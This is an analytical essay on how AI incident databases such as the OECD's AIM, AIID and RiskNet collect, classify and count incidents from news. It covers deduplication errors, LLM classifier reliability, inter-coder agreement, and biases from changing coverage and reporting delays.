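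The hand-coded dataset was also designed to record local events, and ICEWS mainly to record strategic interactions, often between states. Some of the disagreement may therefore reflect different ideas of which protests to include, and human coders disagree about that too.

### The Nigerian kidnapping maps

In May 2014, the data-journalism site FiveThirtyEight used GDELT to show that kidnapping in Nigeria was rising rapidly. The Islamist group Boko Haram had abducted more than 200 schoolgirls from the town of Chibok on 14 April. According to OpenNews' *GDELT and the Problem of Decontextualized Data*, FiveThirtyEight's first article reported 2,285 kidnappings in the first four months of the year, including 151 on the day of the Chibok abduction. The GDELT Project's blog post *FiveThirtyEight Explores Nigerian Kidnapping Trends Using GDELT* (2014) called the work a "great timeline analysis".

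Most of those 151 "kidnappings" were reports of the same one, in Chibok. GDELT tries to remove duplicates, but the stories about Chibok contradicted each other. The reported number of girls went from more than 100 to 200, down to 130, up to 234 and finally to 276. Software could easily treat stories with such different details as separate events.

FiveThirtyEight then published an animated map and a map of kidnappings per 100,000 people. A hot spot appeared in Kaduna, in central Nigeria, because GDELT placed a kidnapping at the centre of the country when a story gave no more specific location. Critics soon pointed out the errors, and FiveThirtyEight added a long correction, which Salon's *FiveThirtyEight issues brutally honest correction* (2014) reproduces. The editors wrote that they should have referred only to "media reports of kidnappings", and that they should not have mapped even those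 reports over time without adjusting for the growing number of media reports.

That adjustment would not have been enough. FiveThirtyEight had already tried dividing the kidnapping reports by all of GDELT's records for each day, and OpenNews objected that the result revealed a lot about the world's media and very little about kidnapping in Nigeria. Someone who knew the country might have doubted the chart. It showed far fewer daily kidnappings in the 2000s than in early 2014, although a rebel group in the Niger Delta had kidnapped people much more often in the 2000s than Boko Haram did later.

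### How AIM processes a story

AIM avoids the most basic of these mistakes because it groups articles before counting anything. Suppose a hospital's AI system wrongly gives a patient low priority, the patient dies, and five newspapers cover the death. Event Registry, the commercial news service behind AIM, groups the five articles, tags the group with AI-related concepts and supplies a summary.

According to the OECD, the next steps use OpenAI's language models. GPT-4o mini, a small model, reads each group's summary and discards the group if it seems unrelated to AI incidents or hazards. GPT-4o, a larger model, then classifies each remaining group as an incident, a hazard or unrelated.

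The same two models then classify the full text of each of the five articles, and the group of articles gets the most common label. If the models classified three of the articles as hazards because they focused on the risk of similar errors in other hospitals, AIM would record a hazard even though a patient had died. The vote can correct an occasional misreading, but it helps less when newspapers have copied the same agency report, because the models are likely to make the same mistake each time.

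Another model, o3-mini, writes a title and summary and fills in details such as the country, severity and type of harm. It works from three articles by different outlets, chosen partly by how highly each outlet ranks in its own country. Finally, the software finds the ten existing AIM summaries most similar to the new one, and o3-mini decides whether any describes the same event. If none does, AIM creates a new record.

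AIM adds articles to a record for four days. The OECD says this captures the peak of media coverage, but that later articles are likely to become a separate event. Serious harms tend to stay in the news longest. An inquest, a lawsuit and a verdict could each bring the hospital death back into the news and create another record. AIM writes the summary when it first adds the record, so later findings about the cause would not change the summary.

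Two entries from 1 December 2026 on the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* (AIM) show how grouping news reports can go wrong. One describes an AI-assisted attack on Canadian government networks that affected 4,600 people and organisations. The other combines what appears to be the same attack with a British test in which OpenAI's GPT-6 models broke into a simulated company network, so AIM seems to have counted the Canadian attack twice. AIM filed the combined entry under the United Kingdom and classified it as an incident, with an explanation that discusses only the test and treats the break-in as "realized harm". Because the network was simulated, this resembles the older mistake of coding a planned or hypothetical event as a real one.

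AIM labelled eight of the twenty latest entries on the site as hazards. They include the official warnings and forecasts mentioned earlier, new Chinese export controls on robots, and a rumour that an AI company had broken RSA-2048, a widely used form of encryption. Experts had found no evidence for the rumour. Only one entry, about fake posts targeting the Bangladeshi army, describes something people had already done with AI. The other seven are not near misses, though they might help an analyst follow what people are worried about.

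Some of the incidents are not single events either. An entry dated 30 November 2026 covers United Nations reports on sex traffickers' use of AI and deepfakes, including a 78 percent rise between 2019 and 2024 in identified victims who were minors. AIM assigned several years of abuse to one date and one country, Romania. Another entry treats the loss of American farmland to data centres as one incident. A story about the anniversary of Pearl Harbor causes a similar dating error, although that attack did happen on a single day.

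AIM publishes a model-written explanation with each label, which makes these problems easier to find. Some explanations mention categories, such as "complementary information" and "beneficial use", that do not appear in the OECD's description of its method. The OECD has probably changed the models' instructions since writing that description. The description also gives AIM's average daily output as around 10 incidents or hazards in one place and 30 in another. If a change in the instructions caused some of that difference, the count could have risen without any change in actual events.

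The OECD published test results for the software it used before November 2024. According to the OECD's *Event Registry data*, 89 percent of the sentences that the software accepted described an AI incident (its precision), and it found 90 percent of the sentences that described one (its recall). It was much weaker at identifying the type of harm, with a combined score of 57 out of 100. The description of the newer system includes no such scores.

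The software probably performs worse on ordinary news than even the older results indicate. The test contained 245 examples of incidents and only 94 of other things, although the OECD deliberately chose difficult ones. AIM now examines about 1,000 AI-related groups a day to find its 10 or so incidents and hazards. If 10 of those groups were genuine, and the software found 9 of them but wrongly accepted 2 percent of the other 990, it would add about 20 false records to the 9 true ones.

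### Separating events from discussion

*RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) treats warnings and opinions more strictly. Its dataset, published in June 2026, draws on AIID, AIAAIC and hundreds of millions of English and Chinese news articles. A language model first selects articles about AI risks. To count as a report of an event, an article must also identify a main actor, a type of incident, an AI system, and either a time or a place. The software classes the rest as discussion and excludes them from its reconstruction of incidents.

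Most of the articles about AI risks discuss them in general terms and do not report specific events. In a random sample of 2,000 AI-related articles that people had labelled, 193 reported specific events, 407 discussed risks more generally, and 1,400 did not concern AI risks. Across the whole dataset, about 265,000 of 777,000 risk-related articles qualified as reports of events.

On the labelled sample, the software identified event reports with a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.76. It found about 147 of the 193 real event reports and wrongly labelled about 16 others as event reports. Zhang and colleagues chose to be cautious so that the records they kept would be reliable. The rule would probably exclude the Danish central bank's warning and the Fitch stress test from AIM, but at this level of accuracy it would also lose nearly a quarter of the articles about real events.

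Zhang and colleagues then had to decide which articles described the same incident. For each article, their software searches for similar ones by the full text and by a summary of details such as the actors, cause and outcome. A second model estimates whether each pair concerns the same incident.

The size of the groups depends heavily on how the software combines these pairs. Suppose article A seems to match B, and B seems to match C. A loose rule would group all three, even if A and C had nothing in common. When Zhang and colleagues tried this, a few false matches joined one incident to another until a single "incident" contained more than 260,000 articles. They then switched to a strict rule that adds an article to a group only if it matches every article already there. The largest group in the final dataset has 151 articles.

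The strict rule causes the opposite error. In a test with 351 real incidents, the software produced 476 groups, or 36 percent too many, yet it still scored 0.895 out of 1. The score measures how well each incident's articles overlap with the best-matching group, so it barely penalises leftover groups. If the software put nine of an incident's ten articles in one group and the tenth on its own, the incident would score 0.95, but a database would count it twice.

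The 36 percent excess probably grows as the media pay more attention to AI, because the software has more chances to leave out an article when an incident has forty than when it has two. A growing excess would distort trends, unlike a constant one. The test may also have been easier than ordinary use, because its articles came from AIID and AIAAIC, which had already selected them and had supplied the matching model's training data.

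### What language models fix

Language models use context, so they should make far fewer mistakes with football matches and parliamentary debates than dictionary-based coders do. A study by He and colleagues found some evidence that they understand text better. On a task that only required sorting 802 examples into cooperation or conflict, a dictionary-based coder scored 0.672 out of 1, while four language models given detailed instructions averaged 0.794.

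They also tried a harder task, with 1,033 examples and 15 categories of action from PLOVER. The score, macro-F1, combines precision and recall for each category and averages the results across categories, so a coder cannot score well by getting only the common categories right.

| Coder | Score on 15 categories |
|---|---|
| Dictionary-based coder | 0.463 |
| Language models, category names only | 0.457 |
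| Language models, short definitions | 0.574 |
| Language models, detailed rules and examples | 0.633 |
| Specialised system with hand-written rules | 0.824 |

Without definitions, the language models did no better than the dictionary. Detailed instructions helped them separate promised aid from delivered aid, or a spoken demand from a protest march. The specialised system did much better than both the dictionary and the language models. It also uses a language model, but prompts it with a series of questions written by experts. Careful rules about what counts as an event seem to matter at least as much as a model's ability to process ordinary English.

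He and colleagues then reversed the order of the categories in the detailed instructions without changing the definitions. The models changed 21 percent of their answers on a subset of 312 examples. Their overall accuracy barely moved, from 0.619 to 0.625, because the new errors roughly balanced the corrections. Someone who checked only the average would miss these changes, which could matter a great deal to an analyst following a rare type of event, because a few changed labels might look like a trend.

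The models in these tests had only 7 to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and were much weaker than the leading models of 2026. Better models would probably score higher and might be less sensitive to the order of the instructions. He and colleagues did not test that, or check whether rearranging the codebook would also change human coders' answers.

Dates and places also remain difficult to identify. The system behind POLECAT, the dataset that replaced ICEWS, uses an earlier kind of language model. *Measurement of event data from text* reports that this system identified the actor correctly in 89 percent of cases, the target in 69 percent, the date in 71 percent and the location in 69 percent. If these errors were independent, the system would get all four details right about 30 percent of the time (0.89 × 0.69 × 0.71 × 0.69). The real figure is probably higher,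 because a confusing article may cause several errors at once.

Language models also make it harder to keep a series consistent. A dictionary coder always produces the same records from the same reports, so researchers can reproduce an old dataset by rerunning the coder. A monitor's count may jump when it switches to a better language model. The monitor can avoid the jump by recoding its whole archive with the new model, as the OECD was doing for AIM's records from before November 2024.

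*Large Language Models Are Effective Human Annotation Assistants* (2025) concluded that the models were useful for helping people code events but performed poorly on their own. Similarly, He et al. recommend systems that send doubtful cases to a person. AIM could classify each story twice, with the definitions in a different order each time, and ask an editor to settle any disagreement. If the two classifications differed for a fifth of its 10 to 30 daily records, the editor would have two to six cases to check each day. Finding incidents that the models had wrongly rejected would take much longer, because AIM discards more than 950 groups of articles a day.

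## How far coders agree on what an event is

If AIM sent its doubtful stories to an editor, a second editor might classify some of them differently. *Data coding and inter-rater reliability (IRR)*, a guide from the human rights data analysis group HRDAG, attributes such differences to how each person interprets the material and how careful they are. Training and shorter hours can make coders more careful, but careful coders still interpret reports differently.

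Coders can read the same article correctly and still record different events. If an article reports that a delivery driver fell asleep and crashed after scheduling software assigned a run of night shifts, one coder might record an injury caused by AI, another might blame tiredness and record nothing, and a third might record a breach of labour rights affecting every driver at the company. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) point out in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* that blaming an AI system means judging what would have happened without it, which may be impossible to know.

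Demarest and Langer (2019), in *How Events Enter (or Not) Data Sets*, compare coders to interviewers in an opinion survey, because both help decide who or what enters the sample. Vague definitions can make the data unreliable, with random errors, or biased, with errors mostly in one direction.

### Agreement beyond chance

Researchers measure these differences by giving several coders the same documents. The share of documents on which they agree is easy to calculate, but when incidents are rare, it overstates how well coders agree on what counts as one. In an invented example, two coders read the same 1,000 articles about AI, and each marks 50 as incidents. Even if they mark entirely different articles, they agree on the 900 that neither marked, which is 90%.

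| | Coder B: incident | Coder B: not an incident | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: incident | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Coder A: not an incident | 30 | 920 | 950 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The coders agree on 940 articles, or 94 percent. If each had picked 50 articles at random, they would still have agreed on about 90.5 percent (0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.905), nearly always because neither had picked the article.

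Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the chance agreement from the observed agreement, then dividing the result by 1 minus the chance agreement. Here it is (0.94 − 0.905) ÷ (1 − 0.905), or about 0.37, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 would mean no more than chance. The score is low because the coders agreed on only 20 of the 80 articles that at least one of them marked as incidents.

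If each coder had marked half the articles as incidents, the same 94 percent agreement would have given a kappa of 0.88. A kappa from a test with many incidents is therefore a poor guide to how coders would perform on ordinary news, where incidents are rare. On a common scale, values from 0.41 to 0.60 count as moderate agreement and values from 0.61 to 0.80 as substantial, but these cut-offs are only conventions. Kappa also doesn't measure accuracy, since two coders who were taught the same mistake could agree perfectly.

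### Human coders in conflict research

Schrodt and Yonamine estimate that human coders sustain at best about 70 percent accuracy over a long project. The figure is only a rough guide, because they base it on experience and anecdotal reports from several projects, and they developed coding software themselves. They also describe an attempt by VRA, a company that makes such software, to get human coders to agree on a set of answers. VRA never produced results, apparently because the coders never came close to a consensus.

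Low agreement between coders can cause systematic errors and lead to wrong conclusions, though researchers often assume it only adds noise. Ruggeri, Gizelis and Dorussen (2011) found this when they tested the assumption on their own data about United Nations peacekeeping, in *Events Data as Bismarck's Sausages?*. Such errors could easily arise if coders divided the work by country, because a country assigned to a lenient coder would seem to have more events than one assigned to a strict coder. Similarly, if a more lenient editor joined AIID, the number of incidents would appear to rise.

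King and Lowe (2003), in *An Automated Information Extraction Tool for International Conflict Data*, describe their study as the first evaluation of event-coding software by people independent of its makers. They tested VRA's program, which sorted the opening sentences of Reuters stories into 157 types of event, on news about the former Yugoslavia from 1991 to 1995.

The events that most interested King and Lowe were very rare. Among about 45,000 events, the program found 10,605 neutral comments but only 35 threats of military attack and four apologies. In a random sample, coders would have had to read more than 2,500 neutral comments for every apology. King and Lowe instead took up to five sentences from each of the program's categories, plus 25 that it could not classify, 711 in total. Eight graduate students agreed on the correct answers. Three undergraduates with no experience of coding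 events then classified the same sentences, using the program's documentation.

When King and Lowe gave every category equal weight, the program chose the right one 26 percent of the time, and the three undergraduates 23, 26 and 32 percent. When they counted only the broad category, the program scored 55 percent and the undergraduates 39, 48 and 55 percent. When they gave common events more weight, the program scored 52 percent on the detailed categories, slightly above all three undergraduates. The program was about as accurate as the undergraduates, but mostly because they also found the task very hard.

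The program did much worse on sentences that described no event, recognising only 23 percent of them, while the undergraduates recognised at least 92 percent. King and Lowe thought this mattered little, because few sentences lacked an event (their totals imply about a tenth) and the false records did not favour any particular type of event. AIM has to reject more than 95 percent of the groups of articles it examines, so false records could seriously inflate its total.

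### Using people as the yardstick

King and Lowe treated the graduate students' consensus as the truth. Each student first coded about an eighth of the sentences, and the group then cross-checked and discussed them until everyone was convinced. This probably removed most careless errors, but it doesn't measure how often the eight students would have agreed working alone.

Errors in the hand-coded data used to test a program can make the program look less accurate than it is. If the program and the human coders are each right 90 percent of the time on a yes-or-no question, and their errors are unrelated, they will agree only 82 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). The weak match that Wang and colleagues found between automated protest data and a hand-coded dataset may therefore be partly due to the human coders' errors.

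If the program was trained on decisions by the same people who wrote the answer key, it may repeat their mistakes, which would make its score too high. This is a particular risk with AI incidents, because the editors' existing decisions are the obvious material for both training and testing a classifier.

### What each AI database includes

Even coders who agree on what happened may have to record it differently because their databases have different rules. AIID's eighth incident is a near harm in which Uber's autonomous cars ran red lights. Under the OECD's definitions, a car that runs a red light without hurting anyone is only a hazard.

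AIAAIC would probably include it too. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) quotes AIAAIC's definition of an incident, which covers a sudden event that becomes public and "causes or potentially causes harm". A credit-scoring system that slowly disadvantages a neighbourhood fits that definition badly, but AIAAIC could still include it as a controversy if people objected.

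AIID has a separate category, "issues", for harms that have not yet happened or that nobody has detected. Paeth and colleagues plan to align this category with the OECD's "hazards". That would make the databases easier to compare, but any change in what AIID accepts could also alter the trend in its data.

AIM is larger than AIID only partly because it includes hazards. When Mengesha and colleagues compared the databases in 2026, AIM had 9,218 incidents excluding hazards, about six times AIID's 1,460, even though AIID's total included near harms that would count as hazards in AIM.

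Search methods can create similar gaps. Ledford (2025), in *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, looked for harm to workers in both databases and found 600 incidents in AIM but 57 in AIID. In AIM, Ledford used a filter based on automatic labels to select American incidents affecting "workers" between January 2023 and August 2024. AIID had no such filter, so Ledford searched all 721 incidents for words such as "hiring" and "workplace", found 126 possible matches and kept 57 after reading the reports.

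Ledford left harms that had not happened out of the AIID list, but 35 percent of the AIM incidents were labeled "future threat". Removing those leaves about 390 AIM incidents. If we also compare AIM's automatic matches with AIID's 126 keyword matches, instead of the 57 Ledford chose by hand, the ratio falls from more than ten to one to about three to one.

The comparison is still not fair. Ledford apparently did not limit the AIID search by country or year, and limiting it would have widened the gap again. AIM's "workers" label also covered people who build AI systems, while Ledford left out AIID incidents about hiring and firing inside AI companies. Keywords varied greatly in how well they worked, with all six incidents that matched "scheduling" being about labour, compared with 11 of the 33 that matched "compensation". Neither 600 nor 57 is a good estimate of how often AI harms workers,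 and the ratio between them is little help in judging which database is more complete.

### One incident or thousands

Databases also differ in how much they put into a single record. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, an algorithm contributed to false fraud accusations against many families, and some lost their children to foster care. AIID lists the whole scandal as one incident. Paeth and colleagues describe the tension between this approach and recording the harm to each family separately. The incident's start date is also unclear, because no outsider knows exactly when the faulty software came into use.

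AIID's editors often have to divide up a story the way journalists do. Some Tesla crashes have their own entries, but a federal investigation into more than a dozen fatal crashes has a single entry. One deepfake of Olena Zelenska, Ukraine's first lady, counts as one incident, and so does an entire Russian disinformation campaign in Latin America. AIID's founder and colleagues have proposed recording repeated failures as "variants" of a known incident if they involve the same system, similar causes and similar harm.

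Mengesha and colleagues show how much this choice can affect a trend. They used a language model to search AIID for entries about chatbots and self-harm, and found two for 2024 and twelve for 2025. When they counted only entries about individual people, the number rose from two to six. But when the language model estimated the number of harms described in each entry, the total rose from two to at least 10,014, and perhaps as many as 110,025.

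Two of the twelve entries accounted for nearly all of that jump. One covered OpenAI's statement about how many of its users showed signs of suicidal thoughts, and the other covered an assessment of chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote harm. So the same database could show a threefold, sixfold or more than five-thousandfold increase in the problem in a year. In AIM, matching entries rose from eight to 77, but only from one to three after the researchers removed duplicates and general stories.

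The right unit depends on the purpose. An engineer trying to fix a chatbot may need only one entry for each kind of failure, while a court has to consider every victim. Analysts measuring a trend have to choose the unit before they look at the results. Mengesha and colleagues recommend starting with a question that specifies who or what is at risk, what exposes them to harm, which event to count and over what period. Databases could make this easier by recording the number of people harmed, or a range, separately from the number of entries.

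### Language models as classifiers

*Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes the original design of the MIT tracker. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet first summarised the reports on an incident, identified the harms, and classified the type of risk and its cause. In response to a second request, it rated the severity of harm in ten categories, including physical harm, financial loss and invasion of privacy. For this step, the model received only structured information about the harms, because commentary in the original articles had led to mistakes. It also wrote a short reason for each decision so that people could investigate errors.

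Spot-checks suggested that the tracker's severity rating differed from a person's by one or two points for about 20 percent of incidents, and by much more for some. Users can select incidents above a chosen severity, so a one-point error can move an incident into or out of the most serious group.

MIT has since reported that the classifier agrees with an expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other. It has not published a figure, but says an article is forthcoming. The comparison may favour the classifier, because a consensus smooths out individual experts' quirks and so is usually easier to agree with than a single expert. A fairer comparison would be with how well an expert agrees with a consensus they did not help to form.

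Mengesha and colleagues do give kappa values for their own language-model search tool. Three people checked a sample of AIID incidents for injuries or damage involving autonomous vehicles, and four checked a sample for self-harm involving chatbots. Each person decided whether an incident involved the right subject, such as a sufficiently autonomous car, and the right harm.

| Judgement | Average kappa between people | Average kappa between the model and people |
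|---|---|---|
| Vehicles: right subject | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Vehicles: right harm | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| Vehicles: both | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Chatbots: right subject | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| Chatbots: right harm | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Chatbots: both | 0.68 | 0.81 |

People agreed only moderately on the vehicle incidents, although a car crash is one of the most clear-cut AI harms. One likely reason is that the question excluded cars with only basic driver assistance, and news reports do not always make clear how automated a car was.

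On the combined judgement, the model agreed with people more than people agreed with each other. This can happen if the model makes fewer errors than people do. Two people who are each right 80 percent of the time on a yes-or-no question, with unrelated errors, will agree 68 percent of the time, while a perfect coder would agree with each of them 80 percent of the time. But the model was poor at recognising the harm in vehicle incidents, which the combined score doesn't show and which matters a lot to anyone counting injuries.

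The test was also small. Each average comes from three to six pairs of coders, and Mengesha and colleagues call it a "sanity-check". They ran one older model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, only once. In one case the model and a person agreed perfectly on the chatbot incidents, perhaps because the person had seen the model's answers. The results are encouraging for sorting incidents AIID has already accepted, but they do not show how well a model would find incidents in ordinary news.

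### Keeping the record comparable

Changing a database's categories can create false trends. Suppose a database records 100 cases of fraud in each of two years. If its editors add an impersonation category at the start of the second year and move 30 of that year's cases into it, fraud will seem to have fallen by 30 percent and impersonation will seem to be new. Taxonomies do change in practice. For example, Mylius described the MIT taxonomy as having 23 subdomains in 2025, and Sidhu and colleagues counted 24 in 2026.

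Analysts can repair such a break by applying the new categories to old incidents, and Mylius gives this as one reason for using a language model. People would take much longer to relabel them. By 2024, annotators had applied one of AIID's main taxonomies to 214 of more than 750 incidents, and another to 188. A trend based on those labels would depend partly on which incidents the annotators had labelled.

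Reclassifying old entries cannot recover incidents that the database never collected. If AIID began accepting every kind of hazard tomorrow, it would still lack most of the hazards that contributors ignored or editors rejected in earlier years.

A fixed codebook avoids these breaks but becomes outdated. Sidhu and colleagues note that most incidents would now fall under "other" in a taxonomy of AI methods from before the transformer, the design behind today's language models. A reasonable compromise would be to keep a few broad categories fixed for measuring trends and let the detailed ones change. King and Lowe's results support this, since both the program and the undergraduates were much more accurate on broad categories. Demarest and Langer recommend a pilot test, which can reveal unclear definitions before coders classify thousands of events. Paeth and colleagues found that repeatedly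 revising definitions and examples reduced disagreement between annotators but did not eliminate it.

AIID could probably afford double coding. Its editors added 148 incidents between May and July 2026. At Schrodt and Yonamine's rate of five to ten events an hour, a second person could code them in 15 to 30 hours, though incidents with many articles would take longer. The second coder should not see the first coder's decisions and should also check some rejected submissions. AIID could then publish a kappa every few months and notice if one editor was becoming stricter or more lenient. Finding a second coder may be harder than paying for the hours, because the database depends heavily on one editor.

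AIM handles too many stories for people to code them all twice, but the OECD could build a hand-coded test set using King and Lowe's method of sampling stories according to how the software classified them. Suppose AIM accepts 300 groups of articles in a month and rejects 29,700. Coders check 200 of the accepted groups and find that 150 are genuine incidents or hazards. They also check 500 of the rejected groups and find five that AIM should have accepted. In this sample, AIM found 150 of the 155 genuine cases, or 97 percent.

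That figure is far too high, because the coders checked two-thirds of the accepted groups but fewer than 2 percent of the rejected ones. When the results are scaled up to the whole month, AIM accepted about 225 genuine cases and missed about 297, so it found only 43 percent of the genuine cases. King and Lowe made the same kind of correction, using Bayes's theorem to estimate the program's accuracy on all the news from their sample.

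The estimate would still be rough. If the coders had found two missed cases instead of five, it would have been 65 percent. Checking 700 groups would take each coder roughly 70 to 140 hours at Schrodt and Yonamine's rate, and a more precise estimate would require checking many more rejected groups.

If the OECD published the test set, researchers could use it to compare AIM with other classifiers. The OECD should keep some of the answers private, because developers might otherwise train their models on them, deliberately or not. It could also run the full set before and after each change of model. If the new model accepted 20 percent more articles than the old one, a similar jump in AIM's monthly count would probably have come from the change of model.

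## Telling more harm from more use and more coverage

In January 2026, TIME reported that incidents in the AIID had risen by 50 percent a year from 2022 to 2024, and that more were recorded in the first ten months of 2025 than in all of 2024. It attributed part of the rise to growing media attention. People were also using AI far more. According to figures collected by Mengesha and colleagues, ChatGPT alone grew from 140 million weekly users in January 2024 to 300 million a year later and about 850 million in December 2025. If incidents grew by half while use doubled, AI might have become safer per use.

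A simple identity separates these possibilities:

recorded incidents = exposure × harm per unit of exposure × reporting probability

Exposure is the amount of use, such as miles driven or conversations held. The reporting probability is the chance that a harm gets into the database. For example, a hypothetical app gives medical advice that sometimes injures people.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
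|---|---|---|---|
| Uses | 10 million | 25 million | × 2.5 |
| Injuries per million uses | 20 | 12 | × 0.6 |
| Injuries | 200 | 300 | × 1.5 |
| Reporting probability | 5% | 10% | × 2 |
| Recorded incidents | 10 | 30 | × 3 |

The count triples even though each use has become 40 percent less dangerous. The number of people harmed and the risk per use are both useful, because a hospital has to treat 300 people instead of 200, while a regulator may want to know whether the app's new safeguards work.

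Dividing recorded incidents by use is not enough to find the true rate. An analyst who adjusted only for use would calculate 1 recorded incident per million uses in the first year and 1.2 in the second, and would wrongly conclude that the app had become 20 percent more dangerous. Mengesha and colleagues point out that a stable bias cancels out when analysts compare two periods. If the reporting probability had stayed at 5 percent, there would have been 15 records in the second year, and the recorded rate would have fallen by 40 percent, matching the fall in the true rate. Analysts therefore need to know whether reporting has changed, even if they can't tell what share of harm is reported.

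### Changes in sources and methods

The probability that a database records an event can rise because the database covers more newspapers. Suppose a country has the same 1,000 protests every year, and each local newspaper covers 20 that no other source mentions. If the database adds ten newspapers a year, its annual count will rise by 200 each year. GDELT has this problem because its list of sources keeps growing. ICEWS used a steadier list, so its counts are easier to compare over time, but the newspapers on a fixed list can still cover more or fewer events as they hire reporters or lose interest in a country.

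Researchers can check whether a rise in recorded events comes from added sources by recounting the events using only the sources that were available throughout the period. If the rise disappears, it probably came from the new sources. The OECD could publish such a count for AIM alongside the full one. It would miss harms that only newer or smaller outlets cover, so it would be better for measuring trends than for finding incidents.

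AIM's change of method in November 2024 raises a similar problem. The OECD began applying its language models to older records, but it describes doing this only for incidents and hazards that AIM had already collected. If the OECD did not recheck the articles that the old software rejected, AIM would still lack the incidents that software missed.

Rechecking only the records the old software accepted would bias the trend upwards, because it would remove false incidents without adding the real ones the software missed. Suppose there were 300 real incidents a month both before and after the change, and the old software accepted 240 of them along with 60 false ones. Rechecking would leave 240. If the new models found all 300, the corrected series would show a false 25 percent rise in November 2024.

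In the AIID, a change in the editors' research can have the same effect. The database gained 109 incidents between February and April 2026 and 148 between May and July, 36 percent more, but in both periods Atherton was also searching for incidents the database had missed. More than 40 of the 148 are dated 2025 or earlier. Sorting incidents by event date would move these to the right year, but a country whose press Atherton had just searched, such as Kosovo, would still appear to have had a sudden rise in deepfakes.

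The identity strictly needs a fourth factor, the number of records per reported event, because monitors can record the same event more than once. On 4 December 2026, for example, the OECD's monitor listed one fall in the price of Bitcoin as two hazards.

### Dividing by all AI news

The OECD adjusts for growing coverage mainly by dividing AIM's count by the number of AI-related events in the news. AIM's website says incidents have been getting more media attention but have "gone down as a share of all AI news".

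This adjustment works well if the number of news sources grows but the kind of coverage stays the same. If Event Registry doubled its list of newspapers and the new ones covered AI in the same way as the old ones, incidents and other AI news would both double, so the share would stay the same. The adjustment also helps when journalists start writing more about all aspects of AI.

But the share of AI-related events that are incidents also depends on how much other AI news there is. Suppose the media cover 10,000 AI-related events in one year, including 300 incidents, and 30,000 the next year, including 600 incidents. The number of recorded incidents doubles, but their share falls from 3 to 2 percent. The other 29,400 events in the second year might be stock offerings, new products and plans for data centres. These don't make voice-cloning fraud less likely or measure how much people use AI.

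The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) compares kinds of harm by their share of coverage. It sorts AIM's reports into 14 themes, such as synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health, and finds increasing, intermittent and declining patterns in their shares. Comparing themes within the same monitor removes the effect of many changes common to all of them, such as a longer list of sources.

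However, a theme's share of recorded incidents can fall without the theme becoming less common. If AIM recorded 100 privacy incidents and 100 deepfake incidents in one year, then 100 and 300 the next, privacy's share would fall from 50 to 25 percent. The OECD accurately describes its findings as changes in visibility. These findings could help a ministry anticipate what the public will ask about, but they are weak evidence about which harms are becoming more frequent.

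### Correcting for late reports

Incident databases usually undercount recent months, which matter most for early warning, because many incidents have yet to be reported. Epidemiologists deal with the same delay in disease reports by "nowcasting", or estimating how many cases have already happened using the number reported so far.

The simplest correction for late reports is to divide the count so far by the share of reports that normally arrive by that point. If a database usually has 20 percent of a month's incidents by the end of the month and it has 4 so far, the estimate is 4 ÷ 0.2 = 20. One more report would raise the estimate to 25, so the correction removes a false decline but makes the latest figures very sensitive to small changes.

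*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to the AIID. For incidents involving autonomous vehicles, reports came an average of 170 days after the event. The paper's fitted curve implies a median of about 17 days, so a few very late reports seem to account for most of the average. For deepfakes since 2021, the median delay was one day and the average was 17 days. The paper corrected the last six months of the vehicle data and the last four months of the deepfake data. The correction could multiply the latest deepfake count by up to five.

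A median of one day suggests that the measured delay ends when a news article appears, not when the AIID adds the incident. The delay until the AIID adds it can be much longer, as Atherton's additions in 2026 show. Nowcasting also assumes that delays follow a stable pattern, but the pattern changes when an editor clears a backlog or searches a new country's press and adds many old incidents.

### Testing the AIID against California's crash records

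Abraham and colleagues asked whether a news-based database could show what stage a harm had reached. They borrowed the idea of stages from the COVID-19 pandemic, when governments used phases such as acceleration and decline because case counts were unreliable. Their scheme has six phases: no evidenced occurrence, rare, rapidly expanding, endemic and unmitigated, endemic and mitigated, and rare and mitigated.

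People can easily mistake an informal judgement for a measurement. In an AIID blog post, Atherton described deepfake-enabled fraud as "a default business model". Four days later, the Guardian reported in a headline that a "study" had found such fraud taking place on an industrial scale.

Autonomous vehicles are a rare case where the AIID could be checked against better data. California requires every company testing these vehicles on public roads to report collisions within ten days and mileage each year. Abraham and colleagues compared the state's 793 collision reports with AIID incidents drawn from a set of 75 recorded between July 2014 and February 2025.

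The monthly counts in the two series were only weakly correlated, at 0.123. Shifting the AIID series by two months to allow for slow reporting raised the correlation only to 0.199, which was not statistically significant. Under the same rules for assigning phases, the two series were in the same phase in 15.3 percent of months, compared with 9.7 percent expected by chance, a kappa of only 0.062.

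An algorithm that detects lasting changes in the average found five turning points in the state's data. In the AIID's data, it found only two of these, in February 2021 and November 2024, plus one in October 2022 that was absent from the state's data. The three it missed included one in August 2023, shortly before the robotaxi company Cruise suspended its operations that October.

News-based incident counts can rise while collisions fall. After a Cruise car struck and dragged a pedestrian, the company stopped driving, and its reported collisions fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. Over the following six months, AIID incidents involving autonomous vehicles rose slightly, though the rise could be due to chance. Abraham and colleagues attribute it to the media coverage.

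### How far to trust the comparison

The phase comparison exaggerates the disagreement. The AIID had no incident in 46 of the 85 months compared, and the rules put such months in the "no evidenced occurrence" phase. The state's data never fell into that phase, so those 46 months could not match. The phases agreed in 13 of the other 39 months, or 33 percent. If the state's phases were distributed in those months as they were overall, chance agreement would be about 21 percent and kappa would be roughly 0.15, which is better than 0.062 but still poor.

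The comparison also uses 85 months, although Abraham and colleagues say it ran from January 2019 to February 2025, which is 74 months. The appendix does not explain the difference. Its month numbering fits a series that started in January 2019, which would put the 85th month in January 2026, 11 months after the AIID series ended. If they counted those 11 months as having no incidents, the comparison included 11 disagreements that were not real. Leaving those months out would raise the agreement only to 13 of 74 months, or 18 percent.

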